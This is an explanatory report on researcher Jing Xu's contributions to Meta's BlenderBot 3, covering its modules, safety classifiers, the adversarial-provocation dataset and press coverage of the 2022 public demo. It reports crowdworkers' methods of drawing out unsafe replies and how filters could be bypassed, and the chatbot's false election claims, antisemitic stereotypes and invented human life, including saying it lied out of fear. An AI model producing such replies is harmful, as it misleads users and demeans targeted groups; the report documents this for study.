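# Jing Xu's role in BlenderBot 3 and its public release

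## Jing Xu and the making of BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 was an open-domain research chatbot, built to converse on any subject, that Meta opened to the public on 5 August 2022. It could search the internet and keep notes on what a user had told it. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a public website, and Meta's researchers planned to train later versions on those conversations and on users' complaints. Jing Xu, a researcher at Meta's AI laboratory, was one of four equal contributors to its technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), by Shuster, Xu and colleagues.

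Xu's homepage lists a first degree from Nanjing University in 2013 and a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Pennsylvania in 2018, with a speciality in game theory. By 2020 Xu was publishing from Facebook AI Research, as the laboratory was then called.

### The BlenderBot series

Meta's researchers produced four chatbots under the BlenderBot name. The first could draw only on its training and the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation. BlenderBot 2 added internet search and a long-term memory. BlenderBot 3 kept both and used a much bigger language model. Its largest version was about 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2, according to Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

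| Chatbot | Year | What was new | Xu's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 2020 | Up to 9 billion parameters; blended personality, empathy and knowledge | Seventh of twelve |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2021 | Internet search and long-term memory | One of nine, in alphabetical order |
| BlenderBot 3 | 2022 | Up to 175 billion parameters; more modules; a public demo for collecting feedback | Second of eighteen, equal contribution with three others |
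| BlenderBot 3x | 2023 | Training on conversations and feedback from the demo | First of thirteen |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Only Xu, Kurt Shuster and Jason Weston are on all four author lists.

### From a question to a reply

BlenderBot 3 came in versions of 3, 30 and 175 billion parameters. The two larger ones started from OPT, a family of language models that Meta had released earlier in 2022, and the smallest from another Meta model, R2C2. OPT had learned to predict text from a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens, including a large collection of Reddit discussions. Shuster, Xu and their colleagues then fine-tuned it, training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data: question-answering sets, conversations between paid workers, and dialogues about practical tasks. They also included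 some of the original training text so that the model would not lose its general command of language.

The finished system ran as a chain of modules. Despite the name, these were not separate programs. One model did nearly all the steps, and a special code in its input told it which step to carry out. Suppose that a user who mentioned a black cat some time ago now asks which houseplants are poisonous to cats. (The question is invented; the steps are those in the technical report.)

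1. **Search decision.** The model reads the user's last message and outputs either "do search" or "do not search". Its training examples for "do search" included several large collections of factual questions, so a question like this one should trigger a search.
2. **Search query.** The model reads the whole conversation and writes a query, perhaps "houseplants toxic to cats".
3. **Search.** An ordinary search engine, Mojeek, returns a set of documents. This is the only step outside the model.
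4. **Knowledge.** The model reads the documents along with the conversation and outputs a relevant passage. In the dialogue data for this step the correct answer was always a word-for-word copy from a document, because the researchers wanted to keep the model from making up facts.
5. **Memory.** The model reads the last message next to its stored notes and outputs whether to consult them. If so, it outputs a suitable note, such as "I have a black cat."
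6. **Reply.** The system appends the passage and the note to the conversation, each behind its own marker, and the model writes the answer.

When a message needs neither search nor memory, the model picks a name or noun phrase from the conversation and bases its reply on it. Another module writes the notes stored in memory. In the report's example, the message "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes a note about the black cat. If a message holds nothing worth storing, the module outputs "no persona". A safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe in the context of the conversation, checked each reply before the user saw it.

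The copying step tied a reply to a source, but the source could be wrong. Shuster and colleagues asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search, about recent news and had people compare their answers in pairs. BlenderBot 3's answer was more current in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%. The two were about equally truthful, at 51% to 49%. InstructGPT often avoided false statements by offering no information, whereas BlenderBot 3 sometimes repeated outdated or incorrect search results.

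Paid workers also held 100 short conversations with each of several chatbots. They rated 46.4% of BlenderBot 3's messages as knowledgeable, against 22.9% for BlenderBot 2. They marked 2.1% of its messages as factually incorrect, against 3.1% for BlenderBot 2, but that difference was not statistically significant. The first BlenderBot, which seldom mentioned facts, was rated more engaging than BlenderBot 3.

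### What Xu's other papers supplied

The technical report does not describe individual contributions in its main text or acknowledgements. Xu's list of *Selected Publications* is a better guide to Xu's role, because several parts of BlenderBot 3 came from earlier papers on which Xu is an author.

Two of these papers date from 2020 and have confusingly similar titles. *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, with Stephen Roller as first author, introduced the original BlenderBot. Xu led the other, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which compared ways of making that same BlenderBot less offensive. BlenderBot 3 reused the design of its safety classifier, its list of suspect keywords and its stock replies that change the subject. BlenderBot 3 also used the safety paper's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which contains conversations in which crowdworkers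 (people paid online for small tasks) tried to provoke chatbots into saying unsafe things.

The long-term memory also has a clear origin, in *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021). Xu, Szlam and Weston observed that researchers trained and tested chatbots on single short conversations, typically of 2 to 15 turns. To get longer ones, they asked crowdworkers to play characters who meet again after some hours or days. The breaks were pretended, and a different worker might take over a character between sessions, because keeping the same pair together for weeks was not feasible. Between sessions, other workers summarized the points worth remembering from each conversation. The resulting Multi-Session Chat dataset has 4,000 training conversations of three sessions and 1,001 of four. The four-session conversations average about 53 messages.

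Xu and colleagues then built a chatbot that wrote such summaries itself during the conversation, stored them, and retrieved them later. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the words a person actually wrote. The models differed most on the opening messages of a new session, where people tend to refer back to the last one. On those messages, the original BlenderBot scored 12.92. Training it on the new conversations, with room for 1,024 tokens of context, lowered its perplexity to 8.09, and the best version with a summarising memory reached 7.87. Most of the gain therefore came from the new data and longer context rather than the memory.

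The model predicted the next session better when the researchers gave it human-written summaries of past sessions than when they gave it the past dialogue itself. BlenderBot 3 learned to write its notes only from this dataset. Like the summaries, each note is a short statement about one speaker. The phrase "no persona" comes from the crowdworkers' character descriptions, which were called personas.

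In *SaFeRDialogues*, a paper on recovering from offensive remarks, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) collected polite responses to people who object to something a chatbot has said. BlenderBot 3 was trained on these responses.

The search modules owe much to a companion paper to BlenderBot 3, again with Xu as first author. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked 152 people what they would want from a chatbot with internet access and gathered 1,108 tasks, from finding healthy recipes to choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then tried to complete such tasks with existing chatbots, including BlenderBot 2. After each reply, they marked whether it was satisfactory and, if not, where the problem was.

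- If the search query was bad, the worker wrote a better one.
- If the chatbot had overlooked something useful in the search results, the worker selected the right portion.
- If the problem was something else, the worker wrote a better reply.

The conversation then continued from the corrected version, which kept a weak chatbot from getting stuck and let the worker judge later steps. This produced more than 210,000 messages in over 14,000 conversations. Because each correction applied to a particular step, the researchers could use it to train that step directly, and the first public version of BlenderBot 3 included this training. However, the feedback came from paid workers following instructions, and only the demo could show whether members of the public would give equally useful feedback.

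A second companion paper, by Da Ju, Xu, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston, dealt with how to filter the data for later versions, since some users would deliberately teach the chatbot bad behaviour. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained the later version, BlenderBot 3x, on data collected by the public demo, as described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). This work is evidence that Xu continued on the project after the release, but it is not evidence about the 2022 chatbot itself.

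### What the authorship record leaves open

Judging by these papers, Xu probably worked mainly on memory, safety and learning from feedback in BlenderBot 3. Komeili and Shuster had each led earlier papers on conversation with internet search, and Ju led the one on malicious users, so the four equal contributors had fairly distinct specialities. But this is an inference from earlier and parallel work, and the people who led those papers may not have built the matching parts of the final system.

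Authorship is even weaker evidence of who decided to release the chatbot. The technical report uses "we", on behalf of all eighteen authors, when it gives reasons for the release, and it thanks Emily Dinan, a co-author of the 2020 safety paper, for advice on release considerations. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's managing director of fundamental AI research, signed the company's statement of 8 August 2022, three days after the launch, which appears in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Xu may have argued for the release, had doubts about it or had no say in it.

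General searches for Xu's name turn up no talk, interview or post by Xu about the release, though a search of conference recordings or social media might find one. The name is also common. *Jing Xu*, an author page in the ACL Anthology (an archive of research on language and computing), links to two other researchers with that name. The only views on the release that can fairly be attributed to Xu are those in the co-authored papers. One is the technical report's argument that researchers should make chatbots available to the public because data from paid workers "may not reflect the interests of organic users", meaning people who use a chatbot by choice.

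Xu has kept working on that idea. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on users' real conversations, using the users' history and their comments on earlier replies. A Jing Xu was also the eighth of fourteen authors, all at Meta's FAIR laboratory, of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, January 2026), a paper on making models safer and more factual from the start of training. In that work, a stronger model rewrote unsafe continuations of a text so that the new model learned to move from an unsafe beginning to a safe ending. This is almost certainly the same person, since the laboratory and several co-authors, including Weston, match. Xu's homepage, as of December 2025, lists Xu as a researcher at FAIR in New York; whether Xu was still there in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

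## How the safety system worked

BlenderBot 3's safety system drew on the 2020 safety paper, which studied the original BlenderBot. That chatbot had learned to converse largely from Reddit discussions and had picked up some of the insults and prejudice in them. A chatbot that always answers "I don't know how to respond" offends nobody but is dull to talk to, so Xu and colleagues measured both how safe each version was and how much people wanted to talk to it.

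### Conversations with hostile users

Earlier safety classifiers were trained on single messages: about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, 8,000 offensive messages collected for dialogue research, and 16,000 more that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier. None came from a conversation between a person and a chatbot, where a reply like "I agree" may be harmless or offensive depending on what came before it.

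The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset consists of 14-message conversations in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A message counted as safe if it would be acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. Workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe after it appeared. If it was unsafe, they also guessed how much of the population would object: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other workers then checked the labels.

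The finished dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. The workers labelled about 40% of the messages offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages and to 12.9% of their safe ones.

Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers caught. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects. After that, the chatbots gave unsafe replies more often, and the workers wrote unsafe messages less often. Workers also got better at drawing out unsafe replies with practice, both within a conversation and from one to the next.

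The labels were uncertain. When other workers sorted the messages by type of offence, their agreement on whether a message was offensive at all was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other studies of offensive language have found similar figures.

### Two ways of using a classifier

In a two-stage system, a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either as unsafe, the system sends a stock reply instead. In one test conversation, the user said they went to the park to see whether they could take people's things unnoticed. The original BlenderBot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun. The two-stage version changed the subject by asking, "How about we talk about Cheetos?"

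Such a reply is called a non sequitur. The system picked the reply's subject at random from 1,087 topics that the researchers considered safe. They also trained a chatbot to give a fixed, apologetic reply, but people found it significantly less engaging than the original chatbot.

Baked-in safety uses the classifier only during training. For example, a training conversation might contain the message "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the answer "I accept that I hate you too." The classifier flags it, and the researchers replace the answer with a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. The model then trains on the altered conversation as if a person had written it. After enough such examples, it should change the subject by itself when it receives a similar message.

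Deleting offensive conversations from the training data is simpler, but then the model never learns how to respond to them. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods in a smaller model, using Reddit conversations as prompts. A classifier flagged 6.8% of the model's replies with deletion and 0.2% with replacement, given enough weight on the altered examples.

In the full-size model, raising that weight from the lowest to the highest setting tested cut flagged replies to Reddit prompts from 7.5% to 0.9%, but increased the share of non sequiturs from 0.2% to 66.1%. In polite conversations between crowdworkers, non sequiturs stayed at or below 0.2%.

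With baked-in safety, there is only one model to run and share, and someone who downloads it cannot simply switch off the filter. A two-stage system needs more computing power, but its developers can improve the classifier without retraining the chatbot.

### The 2020 results

To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues used 180 hostile conversations that they had kept out of training, 30 from each of six chatbots. Each version of BlenderBot wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether the reply was acceptable. The last column of the table shows how often each version changed the subject in a separate set of ordinary, non-hostile conversations.

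| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to hostile users | Non sequiturs in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 55.0% | Not applicable |
| Baked-in safety (three versions) | 68.3% to 78.3% | 0.0% to 0.5% |
| Two-stage, classifier from 2019 | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Two-stage, standard classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Two-stage, classifier trained on the new dataset | 94.4% | 0.3% |
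| The same, plus a sensitive-topics classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

When the researchers used the standard classifier to check messages during the conversation, the share of acceptable replies rose to 87.2%. Baked-in safety, in which they used the classifier only to alter the training data, also helped, but raised the share only to 75.6%.

The best result, 96.6%, required a second classifier that detected subjects such as politics and religion. The gain over 94.4% was about four replies out of 180, and with the second classifier the chatbot changed the subject far more often in ordinary conversation. Used on its own, this topic classifier also made the chatbot significantly less engaging, and 63% of judges preferred the original BlenderBot when given a choice. Xu and colleagues therefore preferred the safety classifier for deployment.

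The new dataset improved the classifier. On hostile conversations, its F1 score, which combines how many unsafe messages it finds with how often the messages it flags are unsafe, was 80.8 out of 100. The best classifier trained without the new data scored 61.5. A version given only single messages from the dataset scored 78.3, so most of the improvement came from training on provoked conversations, and only a little from using the context.

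The 94.4% figure is probably somewhat too high. The test conversations came from the same collection effort as the classifier's training data, and the workers had been provoking six other chatbots, none of which used the new classifier. People who could probe the finished system and adapt to it might have provoked failures more often. Xu and colleagues asked whether even a 3.4% failure rate was acceptable for a public chatbot. They also noted that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States, and that labels based on majority agreement could miss what offends a minority.

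### A message's path through BlenderBot 3

Meta's technical report describes a two-stage system with several additions. Take again the invented question about which houseplants are poisonous to cats.

1. The safety classifier reads the question in the context of the conversation, and a keyword list flags suspect words. If either raises an alarm, the chatbot replies with a non sequitur.
2. Special checks look for a few subjects, including an intention to self-harm and medical matters such as covid. The chatbot has prepared messages for these.
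3. If nothing has intervened, the model searches the internet, consults its memory if necessary and drafts a reply.
4. The classifier and keyword list check the draft. If they find no problem, the user sees an answer about houseplants. Otherwise the user sees a non sequitur.
5. If an offensive reply gets through, the user can click a thumbs-down icon and report it as rude or inappropriate. The chatbot then gives a stock apology, and the researchers can use the report in later training.

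The classifier learned from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, the Wikipedia comments and the messages written to fool classifiers. The keyword list was probably a minor safeguard. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had tried preventing BlenderBot from using listed words. The share of its replies to Reddit prompts that were flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another, because the model could still be offensive using ordinary words.

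### Learning to take criticism

A system that changes the subject may do so even when a user is complaining about its last reply. Ung and colleagues found that BlenderBot with the 2020 safety layer ignored such complaints more often than any other chatbot they tested. Without the layer, BlenderBot apologised in 19.2% of cases and often defended itself or carried on as before.

They built a dataset, SaFeRDialogues, to correct this. They took 7,049 excerpts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, each ending in an unsafe message. One group of crowdworkers wrote an objection to that message, and another wrote a polite reply to the objection. After checking the replies, the researchers kept 7,881 of 11,246.

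BlenderBot apologised about 90% of the time after training on these conversations. Judges picked the reply they thought would lead to a more civil conversation, and they chose the retrained version over the original in 83% of comparisons and over the version with the safety layer in 81%. The researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to stop the chatbot from apologising constantly. One version, for which the two kinds of data were too easy to tell apart, said "sorry" in a quarter of its replies in general conversation, and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate.

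SaFeRDialogues supplied only about 6,000 of BlenderBot 3's roughly 4 million training examples, but the chatbot did learn something from them. On held-out conversations of this kind, the largest version had a perplexity of 6.2, against 10.7 for OPT with a few examples to imitate. The training taught the chatbot how to respond after an offensive remark, not how to prevent one. If a user complained in angry language, the filter's classifier might flag the complaint and trigger a non sequitur before the model could apologise.

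The version of BlenderBot 3 released in August 2022 did not yet use Director, a method that adds a classifier to the language model itself to steer it away from toxic or contradictory wording as it generates text. This is clear from Meta's technical report, although Meta's launch announcement gives the impression that Director was a further safeguard.

### Why the team dropped baked-in safety

BlenderBot 2 used a variant of baked-in safety. According to the *BlenderBot 2.0* page on the website of ParlAI, Meta's dialogue-research software, the model learned to tag its own unsafe replies with a warning so that the surrounding software could replace them. The page still recommended a separate safety layer.

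Meta's researchers chose a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because their evaluations had shown it to be safer while keeping the chatbot engaging. They cite the 2020 safety paper, whose results favour filters. But that paper tested a much smaller chatbot, and its models with built-in safety changed the subject directly instead of tagging their replies. The paper gives no reason why a chatbot could not have both kinds of protection, and the technical report does not discuss that option.

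Meta let anyone download the 3-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of BlenderBot 3, and a person running one outside the public website could leave out the separate filter. Xu and colleagues had listed this as a disadvantage of two-stage systems in 2020.

### Tests without the filters

Before adding these protections, Meta's researchers tested the raw model with Safety Bench, a set of automatic tests that Emily Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021). The main test has four settings with 180 inputs each: friendly conversations, posts from Twitter, openly unsafe messages, and the hostile conversations from the 2020 safety paper. Three tools then check the replies: a list of offensive words, an older safety classifier, and Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity.

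The figures below, from Meta's technical report, show the percentage of replies flagged by at least one tool.

| Model | Friendly | Twitter | Openly unsafe | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 2.8 | 15.6 | 26.1 | 16.1 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 5.0 | 13.3 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| OPT, no examples | 5.0 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| OPT, a few examples | 6.7 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
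| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The largest BlenderBot 3 model did best in the first three settings. With hostile users, it did worse than both the first BlenderBot and the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3.

It is unclear how much worse BlenderBot 3 did than the first BlenderBot in the hostile setting. The later report gives the first BlenderBot's score as 16.1%, but *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* gives 23.3%, and the later report does not explain the difference. BlenderBot 3 had 50 of 180 replies flagged, compared with either 29 or 42 for the first BlenderBot. Chance could easily explain the smaller gap but is unlikely to explain the larger one.

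The tools are also unreliable. On 500 messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, the older safety classifier caught 49% of the unsafe messages, and 70% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. The word list caught 7% of the unsafe messages, and 94% of those it flagged were unsafe. In the friendly setting, the classifier flagged a chatbot for calling itself "more of a whiskey guy". The percentage of a model's messages that these tools flag is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is offensive.

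A second test used 510 insulting generalisations about social groups and measured whether the chatbot went along with them. The multi-turn classifier from the 2020 safety paper flagged 42.6% of replies from the largest BlenderBot 3 as offensive, compared with 6.5% for the first BlenderBot. The test also counted replies containing no negation as a sign of agreement, and BlenderBot 3 gave more of these, 40.8% compared with 25.3%. It did better only on the third measure, giving fewer replies in a positive tone.

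The first BlenderBot's two figures may be in the wrong columns, because the 2021 paper gives almost the same numbers in reverse, with 24.7% flagged and 6.3% without negation. BlenderBot 3 did worse on both measures, whichever order is correct. The technical report's summary says the largest model was mostly safer than the original BlenderBot, which fits the results in ordinary settings better than those in hostile ones.

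The researchers also checked for bias by comparing how the model handled sentences that differed only in a term for a group of people. It treated the two terms significantly differently in 74% of pairs, compared with 77% for the smallest BlenderBot 3. The figure for OPT was 73%, so turning it into a chatbot had made almost no difference on this measure.

Meta's launch announcement described the raw model as level with similar models such as BlenderBot 2. The technical report gives no Safety Bench scores for BlenderBot 2 because that model had safety built into it. However, ParlAI had published scores for the larger version of BlenderBot 2, with 2.2% of replies flagged in the openly unsafe setting and 5.0% in the hostile one, far below BlenderBot 3's 21.7% and 27.8%. The comparison is unfair to BlenderBot 3, because its protections were outside the model, but it does not support Meta's claim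 that the two were level.

A fairer comparison would have tested BlenderBot 3 with its filters on. Xu and colleagues had pointed out that automatic tools are poorly suited to this, because a classifier will naturally rate replies as safe if a similar classifier has already filtered them. They had used human judges for that reason. The technical report includes no such test of the complete system against hostile users, so the 94.4% from 2020 cannot be applied to BlenderBot 3.

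### What the filters could not catch

The safety classifier was trained to recognise offensive messages, and its training data had no labels for truth, so a false statement in polite language could pass every check unless it touched on one of the special subjects. Copying from search results gave some protection against false statements, but the model could misread even a reliable source. In one of the technical report's examples, the chatbot misunderstood a Wikipedia passage about a roller coaster that had closed in 1982.

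The safety system also had a gap around politics. The sensitive-topics classifier from 2020 was trained on Reddit forums to recognise politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. It recognised politics well, with an F1 score of 88. The ordinary safety classifier could not replace it, because it flagged fewer than 10% of the messages in a set of conversations about these subjects, which people can discuss without being rude.

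BlenderBot 3 probably did not use the topic classifier, although Xu and colleagues had made it public. The technical report does not mention it among the safety measures, which cover only particular subjects such as self-harm and covid. Meta's announcement says that a bot changes the subject when it "senses a sensitive topic", but it does not explain how, and this could refer to the safety classifier and special checks. If BlenderBot 3 did not use the topic classifier, a politely worded opinion about a politician or a false claim about an election would normally have reached the user.

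Even for offensive language, Meta's researchers acknowledged before the launch that users could still get past the filter.

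## The public demo, Meta's reasons and the press reports

The public demo of BlenderBot 3 was in English and open only to adults in the United States. The website opened on a page that described the research. Before they could chat, visitors had to agree to the terms and accept that the bot might misbehave.

### The terms of the demo

Each user had to tick a box, whose wording appears in Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). Ticking it meant accepting that:

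- the chatbot was for research and entertainment only;
- it was likely to make untrue or offensive statements;
- the user would report such statements;
- the user would not deliberately provoke offensive ones.

The terms also let Meta publish selected conversations for research after removing identifying details. The chat page shared each conversation unless the user unticked a box. Xu and colleagues later wrote that adults could "choose to share" their conversations, which sounds more like an opt-in, though Meta's technical report describes an opt-out.

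Users could also click on a reply to see the search query behind it, the document the model had used and the passage it had taken from that document. Another page listed the notes in the chatbot's memory. Meta advertised the demo, according to its project page.

Anyone could download the two smaller versions of the model, but people who wanted the 175-billion-parameter weights had to apply. Meta accepted requests from academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society organisations. The researchers expected the potential for misuse to grow with a model's size. The largest version also needed 384 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, so for most people the website was the only practical way to try it.

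### Why Meta released it

The researchers' first argument was that paid workers' conversations are unlikely to match what the public wants from a chatbot, because what the workers talk about depends largely on their instructions. Paying them is also expensive. The team had already seen large improvements from training on conversations with players of LIGHT, a text-adventure game. In the game, people and chatbots talked as equals, so the model could learn by imitating the people. Imitation would not work when users treat a chatbot as an assistant, because they do not want to be treated as assistants in return. Meta therefore also needed users to judge the chatbot's replies.

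Meta's second argument, made in its launch post, was that a live demo is the most stringent safety test because researchers "can't possibly predict or simulate every conversational scenario". Meta had already run a small trial on the website with members of the public. Users flagged 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 messages, about 15, as rude or inappropriate.

The third argument was that outsiders should be able to study the chatbot and its failures. Google had published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA without releasing the models or their data, so other researchers could not easily build on them or compare them with their own chatbots. Meta promised to release conversations from the demo as well as later versions of the model. Sharing the weights would also save the energy other laboratories would use to repeat the training.

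Meta had a commercial interest too. The launch post expressed the hope that this research would eventually lead to products such as virtual assistants.

These arguments explain why Meta wanted conversations with the public, but not why it opened the demo before publishing a test of the filtered chatbot against hostile users.

### The risks that the researchers named

Meta's researchers acknowledged in their report that BlenderBot 3 still produced some toxic content and that safety tests based on fixed sets of examples could not guarantee safety in every situation. They warned that some users might not care enough to give useful feedback, and that others might try to teach the chatbot misinformation or abuse. Because no method would catch all such users, the researchers said that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying its safety.

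The risk that users would teach the model bad behavior applied to later versions, because Meta planned to retrain it in large batches and the August version did not learn from its users between conversations. Some of the coverage gave a different impression, including Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*. A user's messages could influence later replies to that user, but they could not change what the model had learned. Tay, by contrast, had apparently picked up racist and misogynist remarks from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within 48 hours in 2016.

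The researchers also printed examples of failures. In one, the chatbot claimed to have taste buds, and in another it expressed surprise at being a bot. They warned that it could seem sentient because it imitated messages written by people. Two other examples, from conversations about virtual reality and kidney transplants, showed unsafe replies getting past the filters. None of the printed failures involved an election, and none of the safety tests measured political misinformation.

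### What reporters found

Horwitz (2022), a Wall Street Journal reporter who tested the chatbot over its first weekend, posted some of its most widely repeated replies in a Twitter thread. The chatbot told Horwitz that Donald Trump was still president and always would be. Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* (2022) reports that when an Insider reporter asked who the president was, the chatbot named Trump and added that Joe Biden had lost in 2020.

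Others got similar answers. On 9 August, the technology blogger Gruber (2022) asked who had won the 2020 election, and the chatbot answered that Trump had, "but only because of voter fraud". In *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, CNN's Thorbecke (2022) described a conversation in which it claimed that Trump was still president and that there was plenty of evidence of a stolen election. In a test on 11 August for JNS's *Anti-Semitic robots?* (2022), the chatbot named Trump as the current president but also said that Biden had won in 2020.

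Five separate tests produced false claims about the presidency or the election, so a fluke or a doctored screenshot is an unlikely explanation. Users also didn't have to break their promise not to provoke the chatbot, because asking who the president is or who won an election is an ordinary question.

The antisemitic replies also came from more than one conversation. In a screenshot posted by Horwitz, the chatbot presented a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of the economy as plausible. It told Popular Science that Jews were too influential and repeated a stereotype about finance. When the reporter objected, it defended itself with a claim about intelligence, then apologised and asked about travel plans. In the JNS test, the reporter mentioned reading about the Holocaust, and the chatbot replied that many people thought it was a hoax. It then said that the Holocaust had happened but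 that information about it had been suppressed. Later it gave the correct number of Jewish victims, six million.

The chatbot often claimed to live a human life. It told Thorbecke that it was alive, watched anime and had a wife. When Thorbecke caught it in a contradiction, it said it had lied because it was afraid of getting hurt. Nieman Lab's *Blame Craig* (2022) contains a full transcript in which the chatbot said it had a husband who owned bitcoin. Afterwards, its memory page listed "I have a husband" and "I am a teacher" as facts about itself.

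BlenderBot 3's stated opinions changed from one conversation to the next. When a Business Insider reporter asked, "What are your thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?", the chatbot praised the Meta chief executive's business sense and philanthropy. When the reporter then asked, "Do you have any thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?", it called him "too creepy and manipulative". In Bloomberg News' tests, it expressed approval of Biden in one conversation and support for Bernie Sanders in another.

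Some outlets relied on other people's conversations with BlenderBot. Hearing's *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022), in Fortune, repeated findings by Horwitz and Insider. Meyer (2022), who wrote Fortune's second article, *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, was in Germany and could not use the demo. Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta’s new chatbot to start spewing* also described replies that others had received. The reporter for Vice's *Facebook’s AI Chatbot* did talk to BlenderBot, which claimed to have deleted its Facebook account. The table traces four of the most repeated replies.

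| Reply | Original conversation | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|
| Trump is still president | Horwitz | Bloomberg News, Hearing, Silicon Republic |
| Antisemitic stereotype about wealth and the economy | Horwitz | Bloomberg News, Hearing, Vice, JNS |
| Zuckerberg is creepy and manipulative | Business Insider | Bloomberg News, Meyer, Government Technology, Silicon Republic |
| Life is better without Facebook | Vice | Silicon Republic |

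The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how often the chatbot failed. Reporters were also looking for striking replies and had no reason to publish dull ones.

### Where the errors may have come from

The reporters could see only parts of the process, so any explanation of a particular reply is an inference. Outdated search results probably caused some of the errors, since BlenderBot 3 copied passages from web pages.

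Two replies fit this explanation well. In August 2022 the chatbot told Nieman Lab that Biden had said "yesterday" that covid misinformation on Facebook was killing people, but Biden had made that remark in July 2021. It also told Horwitz that Zuckerberg "is testifying" about Cambridge Analytica, a company that had harvested Facebook users' data, but Zuckerberg had testified in 2018. The wording of both replies could have come straight from old news stories. When the Vice reporter clicked on a reply about Facebook, the site showed text from an article about Cambridge Analytica.

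An old page could likewise have named Trump as the current president. In their test of news questions, the researchers had added "news july 2022" to the model's search queries to get recent results, but they describe this step only for the test. If the demo's searches did not include it, they would have been more likely to return old pages.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher whom Thorbecke interviewed, suggested another cause. People wrote much of the text used to train such models while Trump was president, so the model might have learned that he is president. Marcus was guessing, and both causes could have played a part. Neither explains the claim that Biden lost in 2020, since no accurate source, however old, would have said so. The chatbot must have used an unreliable page or made up the result.

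The opposite opinions of Zuckerberg, by contrast, probably came from the model itself. When Business Insider's reporter clicked on both replies, each listed information from Zuckerberg's Wikipedia page, which may have supplied facts. The largest version of the model chose its words partly at random from the more likely options, so the same question could produce different opinions.

The chatbot's human biography probably came from training on conversations between people, many of whom were playing characters. Once it had invented a husband, the memory system could store this as a fact and use it again. The model could have learned the antisemitic stereotypes in its replies from online discussions or found them in a search, and the safety classifier could miss them when they were politely worded.

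### Pineau's reply

Joelle Pineau, who did not co-write the technical report, responded on Meta's behalf on 8 August. Pineau called it "painful" to see some of the offensive responses but defended public demos as necessary for building reliable chatbots before companies turned them into products. The reporters quoted Pineau and Meta's announcements, not Xu or the other researchers.

Meta also gave the first figures from the public release in its statement. It had collected 70,000 conversations, and a quarter of participants had given feedback. Of 260,000 chatbot messages, users had flagged 0.11% (about 286) as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

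Government Technology misreported the 260,000 messages as 260,000 conversations, nearly four times the real number. This overstated the trial's size, but the percentages were still shares of responses. Silicon Republic reported the figure correctly.

The 0.11% is a rate of complaints, so the real share of offensive messages could have been higher. Most participants gave no feedback, and a user who agreed with a prejudiced remark had little reason to flag it. The figure probably also leaves out most of the false claims about the election, because users would more naturally have reported those under the feedback menu's "Nonsensical / Incorrect" option, which Pineau's statement shortened to "nonsensical".

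Pineau also pointed to the age limit, the warning and users' promise not to provoke the chatbot. That promise was a weak safeguard. In the trial before the launch, crowdworkers rated 31% of users' messages to a smaller version of the chatbot as bad, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. Bloomberg News also reported Meta's claim that methods such as flagging difficult prompts had cut offensive responses by 90%, but gave no starting figure.

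### Was the release careless?

Gruber could not understand why Meta left the chatbot online. On 10 August, Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, called on Meta to remove it until the company could block hateful replies. Cooper told JNS that technology companies had acted overnight against some political speech when they wanted to, and that their failure to stop antisemitism showed a lack of effort. He thought they should solve such problems during research and development.

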